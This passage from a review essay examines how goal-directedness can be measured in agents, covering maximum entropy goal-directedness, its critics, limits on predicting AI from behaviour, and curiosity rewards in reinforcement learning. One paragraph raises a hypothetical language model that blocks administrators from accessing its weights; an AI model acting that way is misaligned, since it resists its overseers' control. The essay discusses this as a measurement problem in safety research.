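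A hungry mouse searching the empty maze and a mouse with no interest in cheese can be told apart by testing them in other mazes, though both score zero in this one. Suppose half of our corridors have cheese at one end and half are empty. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats in the corridors with cheese and 0 in the empty ones, whatever it does there, so its average is 0.35.

Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. Since the stone can't move, its behaviour is the best available to it, so we might have to say that it craves cheese. They grant that MEG may already deal with this case. It does, because the stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese, so its MEG is zero. The upper limit on MEG is also zero, since the stone has only one option and log 1 = 0.

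Finally, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The theorem about influence doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires that the mouse's moves have no causal path to the utility, and here the moves determine how the mouse gets to the hole. But the proof uses that requirement only to show that every policy earns the same expected utility, which is also true here if the utility depends only on ending up in the hole. The only available prediction is then that the mouse moves at random, so MEG is zero. If the utility also depends on the route, a mouse that always takes the longer route can score above zero. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how we set up the model, but the two set-ups involve different goals, and the mouse's choice of route affects the utility only in the second.

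### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's harder question is how to tell one goal from a slightly more specific one. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. In general, the question is how to distinguish an agent directed at a state that meets conditions p₁ to pₙ from one directed at a state that also meets pₙ₊₁. They also ask whether someone who wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it.

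None of MEG's proved properties resolves this. If all the cheese in our mazes is Cheddar, "get cheese" and "get Cheddar" are the same utility function, so they must always get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may also change if we replace a yes-or-no outcome with a finer one.

We can separate the two descriptions by changing the mazes, though. Suppose half the corridors have Cheddar at one end and the other half have Brie. One mouse always goes to the cheese. Another always goes to Cheddar but ignores Brie, so it moves at random when there is only Brie. Their MEG scores, in nats, would be:

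| | Utility for any cheese | Utility for Cheddar only |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to both | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Mouse that ignores Brie | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The Cheddar hypothesis makes no predictions in the Brie corridors, so it can score at most half of the maximum. It explains the first mouse's behaviour less well than the alternative does, but it explains the second mouse's behaviour better. Outcome devaluation can similarly show whether a mouse is working for one flavour or for any food.

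The same method would apply to Rajcic and Søgaard's parallel case from AI safety, a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights. The model might be protecting the weights, or only preventing an interruption to its current task. We could let it finish the task and then see whether it still blocks access.

Each experiment of this kind can distinguish only between the descriptions that somebody thought to compare, and there will always be more. The same is true of other properties. No finite number of tests can show that sugar dissolves in all water rather than only in water that nobody has blessed. We prefer the simpler description until there is evidence against it, and Orseau and colleagues do the same when they give shorter utility functions more weight. The problem of granularity shows that we can't fully specify a goal from behaviour, but not that all specifications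 are equally good.

### Two mice

In the last example, two mice are looking for the same cheese. Each can smell it, each can see what the other decides, and they decide at the same time. Mouse A's move therefore depends on mouse B's, which depends on mouse A's. A causal diagram of this situation contains a loop, but MEG requires a diagram without loops.

Part of this difficulty comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard describe the example. If the mice move at the same moment, each can react only to the other's earlier moves or to what it expects the other to do. If we draw each moment's moves as separate variables, the loop disappears. We can then treat B as part of A's surroundings, like the wind in CliffWorld.

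Unlike the wind, however, B may adapt to A. Suppose A walks away from the cheese so that B will follow, and then doubles back. The detour serves A's goal if our model includes B's reaction, but it looks like a mistake and lowers A's score if the model treats B's moves as random. B also has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

Game theorists handle such cases by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither mouse would gain by changing only its own. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this requires strong assumptions about what the mice know, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Another method takes A's point of view and gives A a list of possible models of B. But B may also be modelling A, who may be modelling B, and so on, so the list soon becomes unmanageable. People seem to stop after two or three levels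 of such modelling.

MEG's theorems don't help here, and the objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon calculate MEG for a market full of trading programs. However, the objection concerns only what we can compute. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent, and mouse A may be after the cheese even if nobody can calculate its MEG.

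### Looking for goals inside the system

If behavioural measures depend so much on the observer, we might examine the system's internal workings instead. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is directed at, and that the result might still hold when the network's situation changes. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which read a language model's activations, were an early attempt at something similar. Rajcic and Søgaard have two objections to this approach.

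The same goal can be implemented in many ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A mechanical thermostat and a digital one may both keep a room at 20 degrees without sharing any kind of part. Two networks that seek cheese may have equally little in common, and a single network might even seek cheese in several ways. A classifier trained to recognise cheese-seeking in some networks may therefore fail to recognise it in another.

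Part of a goal may also lie in the environment. A mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing in its head would represent cheese, and it would count as a cheese-seeker partly because the yellow things around it are cheese. Similarly, an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows it.

I think the yellow mouse is a better argument for looking inside an agent than against it. "It seeks yellow things" correctly predicts what the mouse will do when we put a yellow sponge in the maze, while "it seeks cheese" gives the wrong prediction. But the example does show that we can't always read the ordinary name of a goal from an agent's internal states.

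### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but each task drew its points from a different distribution. They then used other classifiers to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in this way.

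I think this conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine what it does with every input, so any difference in behaviour between networks trained on the two tasks must come from their weights. We could often find out which task a network had learned by giving it some points from each. The experiment shows that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from a list of weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this may be due to the classifiers.

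A list of weights can be hard to read because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. No weighted sum of the two weights can separate the first two lists from the last two. In larger networks, we can also reorder the units in a hidden layer without changing what the network does. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, so 1,000 examples may not be enough for a non-linear classifier to learn which differences matter. If the networks had no hidden layer, this explanation wouldn't apply, and the failure would be more surprising.

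Activations are the values that a network's units take when it processes a particular input. Researchers who study them usually record one network's responses to many inputs, so each unit keeps its place and the reordering problem doesn't arise. Xu and Rivera compared different networks, but these were copies of one language model given slightly different further training. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether we can read a network's activations. It is more relevant to someone who trains a classifier on one network and applies it to another that started from different random weights. Even then, sorting points is a goal only in a loose sense, because these networks don't act on anything.

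### Progress towards a goal in the mouse brain

Rajcic and Søgaard find support for their view in biology, especially in a study of mice. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) taught 13 mice to collect water from four places in a three-by-three maze. The mice had to visit the places in a fixed order, then start again. The places changed with each new task, but the loop stayed the same. Experienced mice learned the pattern so well that when they reached the fourth place in a new task, they took the shortest route back to the first more often than chance, although they hadn't yet made that trip in that task.

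The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice and found that 74% of them tracked how far the mouse had got towards its next reward. A neuron might fire in the last third of every trip, whether the trip took nine seconds or fifteen, and wherever the reward was. No signal explicitly tracked progress through the whole sequence of four. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse doesn't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it, because it can represent its progress through a familiar kind of task. If so, researchers may be searching networks for representations of specific goals that the networks don't contain.

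But El-Gaby and colleagues also found neurons tied to particular places. One fired when the mouse was rewarded at location 6, and another fired about three-quarters of a loop after that reward, wherever the mouse was by then. They propose that these neurons together represent the mouse's entire upcoming route at every moment. The activity of some of these neurons predicted whether a mouse would return to a given place, on average up to tens of seconds later, even after the researchers controlled for its previous ten trials.

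These findings suggest that the brain does represent goals, as positions in a plan, which a search for a single "goal neuron" would miss. The evidence is limited, though. The link between a neuron and its preferred step carried over to a new task for only 39% of the relevant neurons, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers also haven't yet shown that changing this activity changes where the mice go.

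Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, suggest describing goal-directedness before trying to explain it. They concentrate on survival goals, such as getting enough nutrition to the body's tissues. They argue that a goal-directed action must happen when, and only when, the organism needs it, and that a marker for the goal, rather than the goal itself, starts and stops the action. For example, an animal stops eating long before most of the food has reached its tissues, so something else, such as a full stomach, must make it stop. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that goal-directedness is a phenomenon in its own right, whether or not it helps anyone explain behaviour.

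This fits their proposal to study how goal-directed behaviour arises, but fits less well with their title. If an animal can make a mistake by following a marker that no longer indicates food, its need for food determines what counts as a mistake, and the animal would starve whatever an observer thought. It is less clear what would determine this for an artificial agent that has no comparable needs.

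### What behaviour leaves open

The sceptics can also draw on a mathematical result about prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well we can predict an AI system in a new environment after watching it in an old one. They generously assumed that the system has a causal model of the world and chooses the action that gives the most utility according to that model. They also assumed that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the old environment, and that we can observe its utility. Only the rest of its model is hidden from us.

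Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and a blood-pressure variable Z is 1 for two of the types and 0 for the other three. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment A works for half and treatment B works for all. The system is then to be used on patients who also take a drug that sets Z to 1. Nobody has seen how the three types with Z = 0 would respond if Z were 1, so the system could hold different beliefs about how well each treatment would work for them.

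| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for | The system would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Another possible model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit everything we and the system have observed, so watching the system longer in the old environment would not show us which one it has.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when we can rule out a choice in cases like this. If a treatment either works or doesn't and the system knows nothing else about the patient, we can be sure that it won't choose A if

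P_B(Z = 1 and it works) > P_A(Z = 1 and it works) + 1 − P_A(Z = 1),

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities we observe under each treatment. The last two terms give the share of patients we have never seen with Z = 1, and the formula assumes that A would work for all of them. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't rule out A. If 90% of patients already had Z = 1 and the treatments worked for them at the same rates as before, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.55, and we could.

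If the system learns that something about Z will change, but not how, we can't rule out any choice, however much of its earlier behaviour we have seen. Watching it in several environments can narrow the possibilities. When we can't see its utility either, prediction depends on how close its real objective is to the one we measured. Bellot and colleagues show that, without any assumption about how the two are related, we can infer nothing from its behaviour about its choices in the new environment.

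This gives the sceptics proof that the same behaviour can fit different minds. But the proof assumes that the system has one particular model, even though we can't see which. Not knowing which of two models a system has doesn't mean there is no fact about it. Bellot and colleagues think the result supports work on designing and inferring the world models of AI systems, which is nearly the opposite of the practical lesson that Rajcic and Søgaard draw.

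### Relative measures that still predict

A measure can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a train moves at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and perhaps 105 relative to the ground, and everyone who measures correctly in the same frame gets the same answer. MEG also has a definite value once we have chosen the variables and the utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard show that somebody has to make those choices, but we can test them by comparing how well they predict what the agent does next in a maze it hasn't seen.

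Rajcic and Søgaard also say that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will of course find it. But Orseau and colleagues' method classed the circling triangle as a device, and MEG fell almost to zero for the most random agents in CliffWorld. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. This is close to the position of MacDermott and colleagues, who describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides.

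A more ambitious reply is that some AI systems really have mental states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether the models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They consider several philosophical theories of representation, including ones on which a state represents something because it carries information about it, is caused by it, shares its structure, or has the function of representing it. They use research on the internal workings of language models to argue that the models meet key conditions of each theory.

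If they are right, some of what we attribute to a language model is in the model and not only in our description. Their argument is also compatible with the yellow mouse, because a theory that appeals to causes already lets the environment help determine what a state represents. But a language model might represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France without having any goal about Paris. To attribute a desire, we also need to know what the model is disposed to do, which raises the questions about behaviour again.

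### Simulation instead of measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers stop looking for goals and instead watch what agents do in realistic simulations, preferably with other agents present. They compare this to training pilots in flight simulators. Researchers would record whether an agent persists when something gets in its way, whether it responds to norms, and how it intervenes in its surroundings, without first deciding what its goals are. For safety, we mainly need to know whether a system will do harm, and we might learn that from a good simulation even if nobody could agree on the system's goals.

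The proposal has no results yet. To make it convincing, researchers would have to show that behaviour in the simulation predicts behaviour outside it, and does so better than a model that attributes goals. One could give the same recordings to two groups of researchers, let only one group use goals in its predictions, and compare both sets of predictions with what the agents do after release. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise part of the problem. They criticise studies of language models' reasoning logs because it is uncertain how the behaviour relates to real situations, and they accept that people may come to use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't include. The theorems of Bellot and colleagues apply here too, since a simulation lets us watch an agent in more environments, but we still don't know from it what the agent will do after an unknown change.

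To call an agent persistent, we also have to assume what it is pursuing. If it finds one door locked and tries another, it counts as persistent only if we assume that both doors lead to what it was after. If it turns to examining the lock instead, we might say that it has given up, or that the lock has become the problem it is working on. Researchers running the simulation would have to choose between these descriptions, and then decide how finely to describe a goal.

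## Curiosity as a reward for learning

Machine-learning researchers often make an agent curious by giving it a reward calculated from its own predictions and using reinforcement learning to train it. What the agent attends to can then change from one minute to the next, although training still increases the same quantity. For example, an agent that gives up on a locked door and starts examining the lock may have had the same goal throughout, to improve its model of the world, and may have switched because it had more to learn from the lock.

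A goal this broad, like the ecologist's supposed wish to be less puzzled, could fit anything the agent did. A formula for the reward is easier to test because it predicts which places the agent will stay in and which it will leave. Researchers have proposed several formulas, and their predictions differ.

### Reward for surprise

Suppose a robot gets a reward only at the exit of a maze. Until it reaches the exit by luck, nothing it does earns anything, so it has no way to tell good moves from bad ones. Researchers therefore add a second reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total at step t as

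r_t = r_t^e + β × r_t^i,

where r^e is the extrinsic reward for doing the task, r^i is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built early versions of the intrinsic reward. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he recalls that in 1990 he used a neural network to predict what an agent would sense next, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the network's error. He assumed that the network would improve wherever its error was high, which he calls optimistic in the paper.

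Deepak Pathak and colleagues took up this idea in 2017 for agents that see the world as images. The reward is the agent's surprise,

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t),

where x_t is the image at step t, a_t is the action, and φ is a network that reduces an image to a short list of features. If the agent thought that an event had one chance in eight and it happens, the surprise is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In practice, programmers usually measure the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones, which amounts to the same thing if the model's uncertainty has a fixed bell-curve shape.

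The features matter because if an agent predicts every pixel, most of its prediction error will come from trivial details. Pathak's group trained φ to infer the agent's action at each step from the images before and after it. The network therefore tends to keep what the agent can affect and discard the rest.

### Playing without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone, without the game score, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded for every moment it stays alive will end up with a high score. Without this signal, dying only sends the agent back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start so often that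 it no longer surprised them.

Agents that used Pathak's features scored better than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, although an appendix to the paper gives about 71% for most of the training period. With features from an untrained network, the figures were 70% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, but some individual results are striking. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became long enough to break the emulator.

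In ordinary Pong against the computer, the agent's games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces rather than points. An observer who knew about the curiosity reward would have predicted its behaviour better than one who assumed it was trying to win.

These successes depend partly on how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and the score often go together because designers, to keep people interested, put new things where a good player would reach them. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random ones. Hadi, in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, describes another failure, shown in a research talk. A simulated swimmer with the same kind of reward never went near a ball it could have played with. It stayed in place and twitched its joints,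 because those movements were hard enough to predict to earn the reward.

Curiosity also helped in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on that reward never found it. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned far more slowly, though some still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

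A simpler example shows why. Suppose a room contains a lamp that always lights when the agent presses a switch, and a screen that shows heads or tails at random. At first the agent gives each possible result a probability of one half.

| | Probability the agent gave to what happened | Surprise (bits) | Improvement since the previous stage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, first press | 0.5 | 1.00 | – |
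| Lamp, after some practice | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Lamp, after more practice | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Screen, at any time | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise will soon prefer the screen to the lamp, and it will never have a reason to leave, because each coin toss on the screen yields one bit of surprise no matter how many tosses the agent has watched. A screen that picks one of eight channels at random would give it more surprise, at three bits per pick. In general, if an agent has a perfect model of its world, its average surprise equals the entropy of what happens next, so it will go wherever events are most random.

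Pathak's features discard what the agent can't affect, but they don't solve the noisy-TV problem if the agent holds the remote control, because pressing the button changes the picture. The screen also doesn't have to be truly random. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent will have the same trouble with anything its model is too simple to learn, or with a process it can only partly see.

### Reward for getting better

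Schmidhuber's answer, in 1991, was to reward the improvement in the predictions instead of the error. One modern version, called γ-Progress, is among the methods compared by Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*. The agent has a current model and an older one that lags behind it, and its reward is

r_t = log p_new(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t) − log p_old(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t).

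When the agent watches the coin-flip screen, both models give each outcome a probability of one half. The difference between them is zero, so the agent gets no reward and leaves. It also leaves a dark room, where both models always predict correctly. The reward is highest for things that the agent can't yet predict but is learning to predict.

When an agent is rewarded for learning, its interests depend on its abilities. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, remarks that someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. As the agent learns, easy problems stop being rewarding and harder ones become rewarding, so its interests can change while its goal stays the same. Some robots use the same measure of learning to decide which of their own goals to practise.

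A drawback is that an agent may give up too soon. Our astronomer could work on her anomalous galaxies for five years without predicting them any better, and then solve the problem in a week. If her reward depended on recent progress, she would have left in the first year. Schmidhuber's agent tries to maximise the progress it expects in future, so it could in principle persist. But it has to predict how much it will learn from a problem it doesn't understand, and based on its record on that problem, it would expect to learn very little.

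The choice of observations used to measure progress also matters. Suppose an agent has no idea how a coin is biased, and the first toss comes up heads. Its probability for heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we compare the old and new models on that toss, the agent seems to have improved by log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. But if the coin is fair, the new model will do worse than the old one on the next toss, by 0.085 bits on average, because the agent has started to memorise noise. Csaky's formula avoids this by comparing the two models on observations made after both were formed, but the reward therefore arrives later.

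### Information gain and compression

Another way to measure learning is by how much the agent's beliefs change. Let p(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to each possible model θ of the world, and p(θ | D) the probability it gives to that model after seeing data D. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

IG = Σ p(θ | D) × log( p(θ | D) / p(θ) ),

where the sum runs over all the models. Schmidhuber and colleagues used this as a reward in 1995. If an agent starts out thinking that every bias of the coin is equally likely, it gains about 0.28 bits from the first toss. By the hundredth toss of a fair coin, it gains only about 0.007 bits, although it is still surprised by about one bit each time. So it would watch the screen for a while, which seems reasonable for an agent that doesn't yet know the coin is fair.

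The exact calculation requires a probability for every possible model, which is impractical for large neural networks. A method that needs less computation is to train several networks separately and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. In front of the screen, all the networks eventually predict the same average, so the agent no longer earns a reward there.

Schmidhuber's most general version rewards compression. Let L(h) be the number of bits that the agent needs to store h, everything it has observed and done so far. When it finds a better way to encode the same history, it gets

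r = L_old(h) − L_new(h).

Storing the results of 1,000 presses of the lamp's switch takes 1,000 bits if the agent gives the lamp a 0.5 probability of lighting at each press, but fewer than 15 bits if it gives a probability of 0.99. The results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin take about 1,000 bits whatever the agent knows.

An agent can earn this reward by thinking about old data. Newton's law of gravity made it possible to describe many earlier observations of falling objects more briefly, so Schmidhuber counts it as a large gain in compression. An ecologist who came to understand her oxygen readings while rereading her notebooks would be rewarded without going back to the lake. Whether data counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can generate all of them.

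Schmidhuber uses this to explain much more than exploration. He calls data beautiful to the extent that an observer can compress it, and interesting to the extent that the observer is getting better at compressing it. He thinks music, jokes and science all appeal to us because they offer this kind of improvement, and he recalls grinning at himself in the mirror as he learned to juggle. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and proposed experiments in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it, to test whether the reward is greatest when their predictions are improving fastest.

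He also considers why designers should build curiosity into an agent meant for other tasks. A sufficiently powerful learner would discover whether exploring was worthwhile, but real agents have limited computing time, so he thinks it is better to give them the drive from the start. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm it. Csaky treats learning progress as the single core objective of both people and artificial agents, but subtracts a penalty for observing, acting, computing and remembering. He lists results that would count against his hypotheses, such as an agent that never spends resources on better sensors even when they would clearly help it learn, but he has not reported any experiments.

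### Testing progress against noise

Hou and colleagues tested a version of the progress reward that uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the second predicts the error that the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's actual error, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

They prove, for a simplified setting, that such a reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that neither can be zero unless the other is. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which I think overstates the result, because the inequality allows the reward to be large when the agent has learned very little. The proof also averages over all the models the agent considered possible, whereas the algorithm estimates the error of one earlier model. So the main support for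 the method comes from the experiments.

In the simplest experiment, a picture of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. The reward from a second method, which subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable noise, took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for part of that time it was higher for the random digits. A third method, which rewards an agent for seeing things unlike those it has seen before, continued to give more reward for the random digits.

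In another experiment, the agent drove a car in a valley, and Hou and colleagues counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the car reached. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
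| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding prediction error worked very well, but only when there was nothing random to watch. Rewarding progress was least affected by the noise, but it did worse than the other two methods when there was none. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 14.6 percentage points).

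In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the progress reward gradually declined, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached a part of the game it hadn't seen before. This looks rather like boredom followed by a new interest, and it happened without any change in what the agent was trained to maximise.

### Wanting to know one thing

People are often curious about something in particular. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who learns that a white-papered wall has an odd splash of dark fluid on it, and wonders how it got there. She knows enough about fluids and walls to recognise what she doesn't know. Psychologists call this specific curiosity, to distinguish it from a general wish for stimulation.

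Ady and colleagues identify five properties of specific curiosity, which can be illustrated by someone reading a mystery novel. Her curiosity is directed, because she does what she thinks will answer her question, such as reading on or asking a friend who has finished the book. It ceases when satisfied, so she doesn't keep rereading the explanation. She exposes herself to curiosity voluntarily by going back to the bookshop for another mystery. Her curiosity is transient, and may fade without an answer if something distracts her. It also contributes to coherent long-term learning, because her questions tend to build on what she already knows.

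*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther et al., 2022) gives the example of a picture of a mug whose writing faces away from us. To find out what it says, we turn the mug round instead of continuing to stare at the blank side. Most curiosity rewards don't produce this behaviour, because an intrinsic reward encourages an agent to return to the situation in which it got the reward.

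This objection is weaker against rewards for progress, which disappear once the agent has learned what it can. An agent can also combine such rewards with planning, and Ady and colleagues mention programs that head directly for places where they expect to find something new. But these agents are still not trying to answer a particular question. They leave a place because the reward there has run out, whether they found an answer or merely stopped improving.

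Ady and colleagues built a small agent with the first three properties. It can move sideways or upwards on an 11-by-11 grid, and when it leaves the top row it reappears at the bottom. There is no external reward. When the agent visits the central square, it becomes curious about a randomly chosen square near the top. It then receives a temporary value function, V_curious, which is zero at the target and negative elsewhere, and follows the rising values to the target. When it arrives, the temporary values reset to zero.

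The agent also has lasting preferences, V, which it updates using

δ = R + γ × V(x′) − [V(x) + V_curious(x)],

where x is the current square, x′ is the next one, R is the external reward and γ is a discount on future value. A positive δ raises V(x). Without V_curious, this is a standard rule in reinforcement learning. Suppose that all the lasting values are still zero and V_curious is −4 at the centre. Then δ = 0 + 0 − (0 − 4) = 4, so the agent comes to value the centre more. At the target V_curious is zero, so arriving there adds nothing.

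Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the central square acquired the highest value, and a trail of increasing values led towards it. The target squares acquired little value. The agent therefore learned to seek out the place that made it curious and went straight from there to the target, but it did not learn to seek the target for its own sake.

Ady and colleagues make clear that they hard-coded the part that recognises the central square and chooses the target. They haven't tried to explain how an agent could notice that it doesn't know something, or predict what would provide the missing information. In our terms, the agent pursues a problem and drops it once it is solved, but a programmer found the problem. The attraction of the central square also comes directly from the altered update rule, so the experiment shows that the three properties can work together, but not how an agent might acquire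 them.

### Zebrafish that give up

Keller and colleagues propose an intrinsic reward to explain the behaviour of a real animal, the larval zebrafish. In an earlier experiment, Mu and colleagues held the fish by the head in front of moving stripes that simulated backward drift. Normally a fish in this position swims to hold its place, and the stripes move in response to its tail. When the experimenters stopped its tail movements from affecting the stripes, the fish swam for a while, gave up, tried again later and gave up again.

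Mu and colleagues also found much of the mechanism. Certain neurons signal that swimming has failed, and non-neuronal cells called astrocytes gradually accumulate these signals. When the total is high enough, other neurons suppress swimming.

Keller and colleagues simulated a fish with six segments and five joints. They first let it swim in a world where swimming worked, and trained a model to predict what would follow from each movement. They then froze this model, fixed the fish's head and disconnected the stripes. In these new conditions the fish learned a second model. The mismatch between the two models' predictions is

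ε_t = ‖μ_new − μ_old‖²,

and the reward, which they call 3M-Progress (for model-memory-mismatch), is

r_t = |ε̂_t − ε_t|,

where ε̂_t is a running average of the mismatch. There is also a small penalty for effort. As printed, the average gives a weight of 0.99 to the newest value, which would leave almost no memory of earlier ones. The weights were presumably meant to be the other way round, because the average is supposed to stand for the slow accumulation in the astrocytes.

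When the simulated fish swims, the frozen model predicts that the stripes will respond and the new one predicts that they won't, so the mismatch is high. When the fish rests, the two models roughly agree. If it does either for long, the average approaches the current mismatch and the reward fades, so the fish alternates between the two to earn more.

The formula for this reward resembles learning progress, but it doesn't reward improvement in the fish's model of the world. An ordinary progress reward would vanish once the fish had learned that swimming was useless, but the frozen model never learns this, so the mismatch remains. The fish is rewarded for moving between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and would still be rewarded after it had nothing left to learn.

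To test the fit to behaviour, Keller and colleagues used recordings from 11 real fish to compare how strongly the real and simulated fish swam just before and after each switch between activity and rest. For the brain, they used recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, and matched each cell to the single unit in the simulated fish's network that correlated with it best. Data from one real fish predict data from another almost perfectly on this test, so data from a good model should too.

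The same tests were run on simulated fish with other rewards, including prediction error, disagreement and γ-Progress, and on simpler controls such as a penalty for using energy. By 10 million steps, the fish trained with 3M-Progress were switching regularly between active and passive behaviour, while those with the other intrinsic rewards ended up always active or always passive. 3M-Progress also accounted for nearly all the brain activity that any model could be expected to explain, and it was the only model to do best on both tests.

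The match to the brain is less impressive than it sounds. Hadi, who organised Keller's talk on the work, pointed out that two patterns account for almost all the variation in the fish's brain activity during this task. A model with many units is quite likely to contain some that follow these patterns. Even the prediction-error agent, which behaved nothing like a fish, explained about 60% of the neural variation. Keller agreed that the scores would be lower for more complicated animals, though he expected the ranking of the models to stay the same.

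Hadi stresses that nobody trained the simulated fish on brain data, so any resemblance tells us something about what the brain computes. This evidence is limited, though, because Keller and colleagues already knew about the behaviour and the circuit when they designed the reward. Its mismatch term corresponds to the neurons that signal failure, and its running average to the astrocytes. They say that a network that learns to predict this reward should in principle contain units with the same functions. It would be better evidence if the reward predicted something nobody had yet observed.

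The frozen model suggests an experiment. If fish learn from early experience how swimming should feel, fish raised in a virtual world where the stripes never responded should have nothing to be surprised by, and shouldn't show the usual alternation. However, Hadi mentioned evidence that zebrafish movement is largely determined by genes, and Keller replied that his account needs the fish to have such a model but doesn't depend on where it came from. If the model evolved, rearing the fish differently might change nothing, so the experiment could support the theory but not refute it.

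## Agents that set their own goals and problems

An agent with a curiosity reward goes wherever its predictions are improving, but it doesn't pursue a specific goal. Designers can also build agents that pick a definite goal, such as pushing a ball half a metre to the left, practise it for a while and then pick another. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

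An agent that sets its own goals gets intrinsic reward for what it can do rather than what it can predict. A robot might predict perfectly that a ball will roll off the table and still be unable to stop it. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) compares this kind of learning to the long immaturity of animals with complex behaviour, which play before they have any task to perform and so acquire skills they may need later.

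### The autotelic loop

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested in 2007 that agents should seek progress in competence. Oudeyer and Adrien Baranes then used this idea to teach robots to move in every direction and to handle a flexible object in several ways.

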